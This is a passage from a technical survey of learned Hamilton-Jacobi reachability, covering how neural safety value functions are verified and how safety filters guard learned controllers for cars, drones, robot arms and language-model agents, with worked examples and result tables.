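W therefore never falls, and l never drops below the value that W had at the start. With T seconds left, a state where V is above δT has W above 0, so the system avoids failure. Every unsafe state must have V ≤ δT, which means that

true tube ⊆ { x : V(x) ≤ δT }.

*ConDR* proves this with the comparison principle, a theorem about viscosity solutions that also covers controls that switch abruptly.

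For the car, V = p − v²/10 wrongly omits the disturbance. It gives H = −v/5 and r = v/5, so δ is 4 for speeds up to 20 m/s. Over 5 seconds the correction is 20 m, and a car at 20 m/s counts as safe only if it is more than 60 m from the wall. The true distance is 50 m, so the correction is 10 m too large. This is because it applies the worst residual for all 5 seconds, although r shrinks as the car slows. The overly conservative V = p − v²/4 has r = −v and needs no correction.

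The difficulty is the word "every", because a program can evaluate the residual at only some of the states.

### What random sampling can promise

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test outcomes instead of residuals. They choose a level c and take the set of states where V is above c. They then draw N random states from the set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. If η and β satisfy

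Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share η of the set is unsafe. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the unsafe share were exactly η. With no failures it is (1 − η)ᴺ, so 688 clean runs are enough for η = 1 per cent and β = 0.001.

Raising the level c removes doubtful states but also shrinks the set. For three vehicles with nine state variables, Lin and Bansal drew about 3.7 million samples. An earlier method that allowed no failures certified a safe volume of 0.56, with at most 0.001 per cent of it unsafe. Accepting 731 failures raised the volume to 0.81 and the bound on the unsafe share to 0.026 per cent. The formula applies to a set chosen before sampling, so an engineer who tries many levels on the same samples must divide β among them. This has little effect here because Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶.

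The same bound can be derived from scenario optimization or conformal prediction. Scenario optimization solves a problem using randomly sampled constraints and bounds how often the solution violates constraints that were not sampled. Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors to bound future ones. Its common "split" form is provably a special case of the scenario approach.

The simulated outcomes can also improve V. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the score that its own controller achieves, weighting overly cautious errors a thousandth as heavily as optimistic ones. With η = 0.01 per cent, this raised the certified volume for a landing rocket from 0.334 to 0.366. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network yielded no certifiable set, but the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19.

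*ConDR* applies the same statistics to the residual. It draws 200,000 random pairs of state and time, sorts the violations from smallest to largest, and sets δ to the 198,137th. That rank is slightly above the 99th percentile, to allow for an unlucky sample. With confidence 0.999, the violation is at most δ on 99 per cent of the sampled distribution.

The 0.999 is the confidence level for the sample draw. If many engineers each drew their own 200,000 samples, about one in a thousand would get a δ that covers less than 99 per cent of pairs. This coverage applies to pairs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, here a uniform one. In the remaining 1 per cent the violation can be any size, so the correction by δT is no longer a proof.

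Suppose an engineer samples distances up to 150 m and speeds up to 30 m/s for the car. A strip 1.5 m wide along the whole edge of the backward reachable tube takes up only one per cent of that rectangle. Random starts rarely land in the strip, but a disturbance that pushes the car towards the wall can steer it there. Taking more samples does not rule out an unsafe region. After a million runs without a failure, the unsafe share could still be about 0.0007 per cent at the same confidence, and with many variables, as in the previous section's 40-dimensional example, even a wide region can fill a tiny share of the volume.

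The simulations of Lin and Bansal contain no disturbance, and they leave the worst case to future work.

### Training the network to err on the safe side

DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so about half of its errors can fall on the dangerous side. *ConDR*, from November 2026, changes both the network's output and the loss. The output is

V = l − τ · softplus(N(x, τ)),

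where N is the raw network and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. V therefore equals l when no time is left and is below l otherwise, whatever the weights are. The main loss is

max{0, r + ε},

which is zero once r is at or below −ε. The margin ε leaves room for approximation error, since a residual that misses its target by less than ε is still negative.

This loss alone would allow the network to label every state unsafe, so a second term, min{|r + ε|, l − V}, pushes at least one of the two inequalities towards equality, as in the original equation. A third term, with a small weight, penalizes residuals far below −ε. The exact solution of the shifted problem is below the true value by at most ετ. Most of the tests use ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, which limits the gap to 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25 in the two-aircraft game.

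The tests cover that game (Air3D), the same game in six absolute coordinates, three cooperating vehicles, and a quadrotor near a cylinder. In the table, a violation is a sampled point where r or V − l is positive. The collision rates come from simulations in which V overrides a simple controller whenever V is at most 0.

| Measure | Method | Air3D, 3 variables | Air6D, 6 variables | Vehicles, 9 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables |
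|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | DeepReach | 25% | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| | MADR | 49% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| | ConDR | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | DeepReach | 0.22% | 1.23% | – | – |
| | MADR | 2.66% | 1.96% | – | – |
| | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.06% | – | – |
| Runs that collide | no override | 26.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| | DeepReach | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| | MADR | 21.9% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
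| | ConDR | 4.7% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

False-safe rates are available only for systems with up to six variables, because the larger systems have no known answer to compare against. On Air3D, four of the five trained networks made no false-safe errors. ConDR overrode the simple controller about as often as the other methods did, except on the quadrotor, where it did so on 1.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepReach. ConDR needed the smallest corrections. For the quadrotor, its sampled δ was 0.158, compared with 0.231 for DeepReach, and its corrected tube filled 7.1 per cent of the state space, compared with 12.4 per cent.

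Some of the collisions in the table may have been unavoidable, because nobody had checked that those starting states were safe. A separate test on the two smaller systems, Air3D and Air6D, used only starting states known to be safe. Against a pursuer that always turns towards the evader, ConDR had no collisions on Air3D and collided in 2.1 per cent of runs on Air6D. Against a disturbance taken from a trained DeepReach network, it collided in 0.4 per cent of runs on Air3D and 7.8 per cent on Air6D.

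Only 0.06 per cent of unsafe states are labelled wrongly, so wrong labels can hardly explain a collision rate of 7.8 per cent. Poor steering is a more likely cause, since the override follows the slope of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right. In an extreme case, the *ConDR* experiments left out the second and third loss terms and the margin, and the network labelled every state unsafe. Its controller was therefore always in charge, and it collided in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent without any override.

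On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR also avoided all collisions once their thresholds were raised to at least 0.03, but they then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR did at a threshold of 0. The case for ConDR is weaker on Air6D, where its tube was marginally larger than DeepReach's when thresholds were set so that each method mislabelled less than 1 per cent of unsafe states.

The margin also protects against errors in the model. If r is at most −ε under the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε, then r is still at most 0 under the true dynamics. The experiments tested this by making the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter kept using the original speeds. Collision rates stayed level until M roughly equalled ε, then rose. This match depends on the benchmark's speeds and units,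 because M is a fraction of a speed and ε is a rate of change of V. With ε = 0, the method failed almost as early as DeepReach. A larger margin tolerated more mismatch, but the overlap with the true tube fell roughly in proportion.

### Proving the labels with a solver

A proof about a network has to cover all states at once. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid checking the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which no trained network satisfies exactly. They fix the controller, use discrete time steps, and check two conditions at every state x, with x⁺ as the next state:

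- if V(x) > 0, then l(x) > 0;
- if V(x) > 0, then V(x⁺) > 0.

Together, these conditions imply that the states with V above 0 form a positively invariant set outside the failure set. Any function that satisfies them is a valid proof, even if it estimates the true value poorly. The same check works for neural barrier functions with small changes.

The program turns each condition into a search for a counterexample, such as a state where V(x) is positive and V(x⁺) is not. If all the functions involved are piecewise linear, this is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input y of a ReLU neuron lies between −2 and 3. Its output z satisfies

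z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ y + 2(1 − b),  z ≤ 3b,

where b is 0 or 1. With b = 0, the constraints force z to be 0 and y to be at most 0. With b = 1, they force z to equal y. The bounds −2 and 3 come from CROWN, the bound-propagation method that also serves for neural controllers. A neuron whose bounds have the same sign never switches and needs no b.

The solver then uses *branch-and-bound*. It first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. If this relaxed problem has no solution, no counterexample exists. Otherwise the solver fixes one b at 0 and at 1 and repeats the test on each branch. SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic conditions, can do the same check. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each switching neuron. Yang and colleagues use two hidden layers of 32 neurons for V and for the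 dynamics. The second condition contains V twice and the dynamics once, so it involves up to 192 switches, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations.

The network can be trained to be easier to check. One penalty encourages neighbouring states to activate the same neurons, which reduces the number of linear pieces. Checking the network for a four-variable quadrotor took 2.9 seconds with this penalty and exceeded a two-hour limit without it. Before calling the solver, the program uses gradients to search for counterexamples in batches and retrains the network on them. This retraining tends to shrink the safe set, because an empty set has no counterexamples. A second penalty counters this by expanding the set to include states that satisfy the constraint and enter the safe set within one step. Without it, the certified set for a robot arm was empty.

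Yang and colleagues verified a network for each of nine tasks. The last column of the table gives the certificate's coverage as a share of the states from which the fixed controller stays safe for 100 steps.

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Final check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
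| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The robot arm is quick to check despite its six variables because its dynamics are linear. For the robot dog, an earlier, unverified network gave a safe value to a state from which the dog then hit an obstacle, while the verified network labelled every state on that path unsafe.

These proofs apply to simplified systems with no disturbance, and they do not cover the time between steps. Where the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear, the solver checks a neural approximation of them, and a proof about the approximation does not carry over to the original without a bound on the error. The systems are also small, with at most six state variables, while the survey by Ganai and colleagues lists learned reachability values for systems with up to 112.

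### Finding whole regions of counterexamples

Gradient search can miss counterexamples far from where it starts. The program then runs the slow solver too early, gets back one more counterexample, and retrains. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) replaces this search with one that looks for whole regions of violations. The program labels random states by whether they violate a condition, then fits a collection of decision trees to the labels, which divides the state space into boxes. It keeps the boxes that consistently contain violations and draws its training examples from them. With high confidence, these boxes together cover a chosen share of the violating volume. The solver still performs the final check, so a missed region adds time but cannot produce a false proof.

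| Task | State variables | Gradient search: coverage and time | Region search: coverage and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 219 s | 97.4%, 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3%, 5,793 s | 94.6%, 1,287 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9%, 8,326 s | 45.0%, 1,970 s |
| Model race car | 4 | none within 150 minutes | 61.6%, 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 7,955 s | 69.9%, 1,732 s |

The gain in coverage on the robot arm is substantial, but the gain in speed is less certain. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the times for gradient search on the unicycle and the robot arm varied by more than their average. Yang and colleagues reported much shorter times for gradient search on the same tasks, about 14 minutes for the robot arm, so tuning and hardware may account for part of the difference. Region search covered slightly less on the cart and pole. Clement and colleagues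 attribute this to rectangular boxes fitting its curved boundary poorly. Most of the networks again had two layers of 32 neurons. A version with layers of 64, tested only on the pendulum, also passed.

They then used the race car's certificate to override an ordinary path-following controller. In five simulated runs with random obstacles and a steering delay, the ordinary controller crashed in all five, the fixed backup controller in four, and the combination in none. A physical model car also drove around six obstacles on a track new to it. The backup controller could crash despite the proof because the verified model keeps the width of the free corridor constant, while obstacles change it. The combined system could also brake when it left the certified set, which the verified model does not include, so the certificate alone does not explain why the system never crashed in simulation.

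### Certifying the neighbourhood of one state

A robot in operation may need a proof only for its current state. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides such a proof for reach-avoid problems with disturbances, and the proof does not rely on the learned value function V being accurate. Training uses a discount that shrinks later scores without changing their signs, so in theory it does not move the boundary of the reach-avoid set.

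The program simulates the learned controller from the current state without a disturbance and records the controls. It then bounds how far the real trajectory can drift if the robot replays those controls. Let Δₜ be the largest possible deviation after t steps. If one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, and the disturbance can add at most e, then

Δₜ₊₁ = LΔₜ + e.

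The initial deviation Δ₀ is the radius of a ball of starting states, which also accounts for error in measuring the current state. If l changes by at most K per unit of distance, its value at the true state is at least l(x̄ₜ) − KΔₜ, where x̄ₜ is the simulated state. The certificate holds if this bound stays positive until the corresponding bound for the goal function becomes positive.

The drift bound grows quickly. For the car with steps of 0.1 seconds, L is about 1.05. After 40 steps, the bound multiplies an initial deviation by 7.4, while the true factor is at most 4.2. After 100 steps, the figures are 148 and 10. Li and colleagues therefore offer a tighter version, which encloses the possible trajectories between linear bounds and solves a *second-order cone program*, a type of convex problem, for each constraint. Both versions ran about ten times a second, with horizons of 15 and 30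 steps. The computation they need grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a whole region grows exponentially.

In one test, a drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate. The problem had 12 state variables, and the other drone's acceleration was uncertain. The controller succeeded in 89 per cent of simulations that began from random states the network labelled successful, and in all of those that began from certified states. In a highway test with ten state variables, the rates were 99.2 and 100 per cent. On real drones, the controller succeeded from all 50 certified starts, although this count excludes a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries or failures of the motion-capture system.

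### Repairing the network's answer on a grid

When a check finds errors, an engineer can use the learned V as the starting point of a grid computation instead of training again. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) extends RefineCBF, a method for repairing barriers, to systems with disturbances. The paper proves that if the computation converges, the resulting set is robustly controlled invariant and avoids failure.

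The intermediate results can be worse than the original. Suppose a network is right everywhere except in a patch of unsafe states around 27 m and 16 m/s, which it labels safe. A car at 45 m and 20 m/s can brake into that patch within a second. If the patch is large enough that the car can reach it under every possible disturbance, the backward computation relabels the car's present state as safe, although the network had correctly labeled it unsafe. Tonkens and Herbert's 2022 guarantee that no step adds unsafe states therefore does not hold for an arbitrary starting function, and the 2026 paper acknowledges this.

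The remedy has two phases. The program first uses the update from section 4 with min{0, H}, which can only lower V, until the safe set stops shrinking and is invariant. It then switches to the ordinary update, which can add safe states that the network had missed. In a fixed environment, the number of false-safe states never rises in the first phase and stays at zero in the second. If an obstacle appears or the wind strengthens, the program returns to the first phase. Like any recomputed tube, the result cannot protect a robot whose current state has just become unsafe, as Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge.

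A variant called HJ-Patch updates only local regions of the grid, because recomputing all of it is wasteful when only a few regions are wrong. It searches for the largest invariant set inside the set the network proposed, so it removes states wrongly marked safe but does not recover safe states outside the proposed set. Tonkens and colleagues ran their methods on ground vehicles and quadcopters, which adapted to new obstacles and unmodelled wind while moving. Both methods still store V on a grid, so the usual limit on the number of state variables applies.

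## Safety filters for learned controllers

A *safety filter* checks each action that a learned controller proposes and replaces any that could take the system out of the safe set. The engineer does not need to verify the controller, so it can be a neural network far too large for the tools that enclose trajectories. The engineer can also retrain it without repeating the safety analysis.

### Switching to the safest action

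The simplest filter switches between two controllers. While V is above a margin ε, the filter leaves the learned controller's action unchanged. When V is at or below ε, the filter applies the best avoiding control, the u that maximizes V at the next state under the worst-case disturbance.

The filter needs a margin because a computer checks V only at intervals. If the car accelerates at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s with d = 1, V falls by about 5.1 m in a tenth of a second. A filter that checks ten times a second therefore needs a margin of at least 5.1 m at that speed.

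The safety proof is short. Let x⁺ be the state one time step after x. Over an infinite horizon, the exact V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x⁺) }.

It follows that l(x) ≥ V(x), and that the best avoiding control gives V(x⁺) ≥ V(x) against every disturbance. Choose ε at least as large as the most that V can fall in one step under any inputs, and start the system where V is above 0. At each step:

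- if V(x) > ε, then V(x⁺) > 0 whatever the learned controller does;
- if 0 < V(x) ≤ ε, the filter applies the best avoiding control, so V(x⁺) ≥ V(x) > 0.

V therefore stays above 0 for ever, and so does l.

The proof relies on two inequalities, l(x) ≥ V(x) and V(x⁺) ≥ V(x), which follow from V being exact. Some cautious functions, such as p − v²/4 for the car, also satisfy them, so V need not be exact. A learned V may satisfy neither. If it is too high in some region, the filter can let the controller drive into states from which no control prevents failure. The filter can also pick a poor avoiding control in a state that V labels correctly, as probably happened in *ConDR*'s tests.

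### Changing the action as little as possible

An optimisation filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the learned controller k(x) proposes:

minimise |u − k(x)|² subject to min_d ∇h·f(x, u, d) ≥ −αh(x).

The constraint is the barrier inequality, so h stays above 0 for any k(x), as long as some available u always satisfies the inequality. For the approaching car with h = p − v²/8, the filter outputs the lower of k(x) and −5 + 4αh/v. The table shows what each filter does at 20 m/s if the learned controller always commands full acceleration.

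| Distance | V | Switching filter, ε = 6 m | Optimisation filter, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | +5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 25 m | +5 m/s² | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | +5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 55 m | 5 m | −5 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 51 m | 1 m | −5 m/s² | −4.8 m/s² |

The switching filter intervenes later than the optimisation filter but more abruptly, taking the car from full acceleration to full braking. If braking raises V above the margin again, the controller accelerates again, and the car can alternate between the two, which engineers call *chattering*.

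The difference matters more for a machine with several inputs, because switching replaces all of them, including those that pose no danger. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues compared the filters on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The arm's learned controller worked from camera images, and its training data included unsafe grasps. Each row of the table covers 60 trials.

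| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| optimisation | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented the spills by stopping the task. The optimisation filter could instead steer the arm towards a safe grasp. With no spills in sixty trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

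This advantage depends on the shape of V. A switching filter mainly needs V to be accurate near the margin, but an optimisation filter compares actions throughout the safe set and needs V to differ between them. With a failure classifier whose output jumped between two extremes, the optimisation filter stalled as often as the switching filter. The version in the table used a classifier trained so that its output changed gradually.

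Of the two filters, the switching filter takes less computation because it needs only the value of V and one stored or learned avoiding action. If the dynamics are linear in u, the optimisation is a small *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly. Otherwise, the filter has to search through candidate actions. On the robot arm, scoring 7,600 candidates with a learned function took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each candidate's next state first was much slower, taking 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates, and 50 candidates exceeded the graphics processor's memory.

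### Checking a fallback plan online

A *predictive* filter checks at each step whether the system could take the proposed action and still follow a safe plan afterwards. It does not store V. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) write the check as an optimisation over the next H inputs that keeps the first input as close as possible to the proposed action. The set of states that the system could occupy at each later step, given the disturbance, must stay within the limits, and the final set must lie in a *terminal set*, a robustly controlled invariant set for which the engineer already has a controller.

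For the car, the plan can be to brake fully until it stops, and the terminal set can be the stationary states in front of the wall. Suppose the car is 60 m away at 20 m/s and the learned controller commands full acceleration for a tenth of a second. In the worst case, this leaves the car 58.0 m away at 20.6 m/s. It needs 53.0 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. If the controller then commands another tenth of a second of full acceleration, the worst case leaves the car 55.9 m away and needing 56.2 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action. The car can instead begin the braking plan that the filter checked one step earlier.

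A safe plan always remains available because, after the system carries out the first step of a plan, the remaining steps followed by one more step of the terminal controller form a valid plan from the new state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove this for a fixed fallback controller without disturbances in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. With disturbances, the argument needs sets that contain every state the system might reach.

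A short horizon makes this filter too cautious, but not unsafe. With d = 1, a car moving faster than 12 m/s cannot stop within 3 seconds, so a filter with a 3-second plan would reject such speeds even 500 m from the wall. A predictive filter also requires computation at every step, and a poor fallback plan shrinks the set of states that the filter permits.

### Filters during training

During reinforcement learning, a filter can block dangerous actions, so the controller learns on a system that includes the filter. The filter may also block actions that the controller needs to try in order to learn its task well.

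*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well a safe controller can perform in the long run. A perfect filter keeps the system in the largest safe set and changes an action only if that action could take the system out. It leaves every safe controller unchanged and makes all others safe. The best filtered controller therefore performs as well as the best safe one, provided that the filter stays in place after training.

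The theorem assumes the exact largest safe set, and a smaller set can rule out useful behaviour. With a filter built on p − v²/4, for example, the car could never learn to drive at 20 m/s within 100 m of the wall.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot, with five training runs on each of two tasks. Both filters used the same kind of learned value function V and avoiding controller. The filter that relied on V allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The other filter simulated the avoiding controller until the robot stopped, and allowed no violations. Because this filter simulates the outcome, a poor avoiding controller reduces performance but not safety, as long as the simulation is accurate. Both filters matched or exceeded the final performance of the unfiltered methods.

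Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a fuller account of the drawbacks. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that went slightly beyond its permitted region, so that a filter would have to intervene. When they trained with the filter, they also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a plan. The *return* in the table is the total reward, which can be at most 250.

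| Measure | No filter in training | No filter, violations penalised | Filter in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% |
| Return, flying with the filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Return, flying without it | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 |
| Rate of change of the inputs | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

The fall in violations is the clearest result. The few that remained occurred because the researchers let the program exceed a limit, at a penalty, when it could not find a valid plan. The gain in return over the penalised controller is small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 14 either way.

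Training with the filter reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than training with neither filter nor penalty. But each step took about five times as long, so training in simulation took roughly twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a physical robot, where each trial is slow and a crash is expensive.

The controller also came to depend on the filter, and its return fell sharply without it. A correction penalty ten times as large restored the average return to 210.7, but every controller in the study still broke the limits without the filter.

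### Filters that work from camera images

Many failures are hard to express as a formula. For example, a robot that sees a bag of sweets through a camera has no list of state variables from which to calculate whether the sweets will fall out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels replaces l. The program then learns V by reinforcement learning from the world model's predictions, so training V causes no further real spills.

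The result could be compared with a grid solution on a simulated car with three state variables. The value function V learned from images wrongly labelled 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. The avoiding controller succeeded from 240 of 250 safe starting states.

A later experiment used a switching filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A controller trained on bad grasps spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter also worked on bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material, probably because the world model had never learned how they move.

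This design no longer proves that the robot is safe, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong, and an error in one carries over to the next. At best, V can show that the robot is safe in the world the model predicts.

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) accounts for errors in the world model's predictions. It measures how far each predicted latent state was from the one inferred from the next image. It then searches a region of matching size around the new prediction and uses the lowest V it finds there. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. Several networks trained to predict the motion still made similar predictions, so a filter that relied on differences between them did not detect the problem, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter intervened in time. Its guarantee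 limits how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius, but it does not limit how often the robot fails.

A latent state can also leave out the hazard. Mootz and colleagues trained a world model on a ball moving through a maze containing a block that only the camera could detect. They prepared 600 pairs of scenes in which the same action was safe in one and led to a collision in the other, depending only on where the block was. A filter using the ordinary latent state classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. With a second encoder, trained only on safety labels, the filter classified the action correctly in both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs.

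The researchers had calibrated both filters to accept at most about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. Such a statistical bound is available for any latent state, and both filters roughly met it overall. But the filter that could not detect the block accepted 15 per cent of the hazards the block caused, compared with 3 per cent for the other filter. It also rejected almost twice as many safe actions. The bound applies to each hazardous action separately. At a 2 per cent acceptance rate, a filter has about a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 50 hazardous actions if its errors are independent. The researchers also calibrated the filters on random actions, which may differ from those a planner proposes.

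A fixed classifier allows only one definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define the failure set while the robot is running, by similarity to a given latent state. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user define it with a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box and the wine bottle. A single learned V takes the sentence and the camera images as inputs. The researchers tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task, with a basic controller that ignored the instruction, and compared it with a filter that received the exact object positions.

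| Task | Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Images and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| | task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| | dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| | stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The filter responds to the sentence. In separate block-moving tests, the arm touched an object the sentence did not mention in 74 per cent of runs, but the forbidden object in only 26 per cent. The collision rates are still far too high for a safety device. Poor vision can't be the only cause, because the filter given exact positions also failed in almost half the runs on two of the tasks.

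Training V also required measured distances to define failure. The researchers considered letting a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judge whether a scene was a failure. The most accurate of the eleven they tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56 per cent of failures.

### Filters for language-model agents

The same idea can apply to software that acts through text. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed it for generative AI, giving the example of a filter that changes an assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such filters for language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They point out that most existing safeguards only block an output, which does not help if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. In their version, the state is the text the agent has received, and l measures an outcome,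 such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A one-billion-parameter language model learns V and generates the replacement actions.

In one experiment, another language model played the driver of a simulated car, and the filter gave it advice when V for its intended action was low. With this advice, the share of runs that failed fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent, and the share that reached the goal rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. When the researchers told the driver model to follow only urgent advice, failures fell much less, from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

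These results show that a filter can help even when it influences the car only through advice. However, the researchers made the test easier by giving the filter the correct steering action, calculated from the car's exact state, so it had to decide only when to intervene and how to word the advice. It intervened at 62 per cent of time steps with the ordinary driver, whereas a safety filter should intervene only occasionally. Training also needs reliable outcomes from a simulator, which Pandya and colleagues consider an open challenge for many of the tasks that such agents perform.

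## The assumptions behind a safety proof

A safe set is a result about a model. To conclude that the machine itself is safe, an engineer needs five premises about the world:

1. The model covers the real dynamics.
2. Disturbances stay within their bounds.
3. The controller has the true state, or a set of states that contains it.
4. The failure set covers the harm that matters.
5. Each control action takes effect when the model assumes it does.

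A machine that starts in the computed set never causes the harm in question if all five assumptions hold, the set contains no unsafe states, and the controller takes the avoiding action whenever it must. This conclusion follows mathematically from the premises, but the premises themselves need other kinds of evidence.

### Whether the model covers the real dynamics

A small error in the model can move the boundary a long way. On the wet road from section 4, where full braking achieves 3 m/s², the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s doubles to 100 m. If the road halved full braking to 2.5 m/s², the car would need 133 m.

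An engineer can assume a wet road at all times, but the car must then keep 100 m from the wall on dry days too. Recomputing the tube during operation avoids this extra distance only if the change in the road is detected early enough. A margin in V helps with small errors, as in *ConDR*'s mismatch test.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn the model from recorded motion and treat its likely error as a disturbance. They train five neural networks, use the average as the model, and take three standard deviations of the networks' outputs as the error bound at each state. The model becomes

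x' = f₁(x) + d₁ + (f₂(x) + d₂)u,

where d₁ is the error in how the machine moves by itself and d₂ the error in how it responds to the control. If the real errors lie within the bounds at every state, the computed set lies inside the true safe set.

The second error disappears when u = 0. Suppose the engineer can only bound this error at 1.5 times the intended acceleration, in either direction. A parked car can still be kept safe by holding u at 0. An analysis that ignores the error's dependence on u has to allow for an error of 7.5 m/s² at any time, which is more than the brakes can counter, so it labels the parked car unsafe.

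Wang and colleagues compared four ways of treating the error on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. They trained the networks on 300 samples.

| Treatment of the model error | Computed safe set |
|---|---|
| ignored | includes unsafe states |
| one statistical bound for all states | empty |
| bound depends on the state | safe, but smaller than with the control included |
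| bound depends on the state and the control | safe, and the largest of the three cautious sets |

The single bound came from conformal prediction with 95 per cent coverage. It was too wide almost everywhere because the largest errors determined it.

They also tested a wheeled robot carrying a load. The controller that did not account for model error let the robot leave the permitted area from both starting states, while the robust controller kept it inside from two nearby ones. Four runs provide little evidence, and the spread among five networks' predictions is only a rough measure of error. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, as they did when Cao and Bansal's simulated car entered a slippery zone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not match the real errors.

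Later methods provide proofs without first fitting a model. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses recordings of states, controls and the resulting rates of change of the state. It needs a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much those rates can differ between nearby states. If full braking slowed the car by 4 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, then full braking at 22 m/s must slow it by at least 3.6 m/s². This limit gives a lower bound on the Hamiltonian H, and using a lower H can only shrink the computed safe set.

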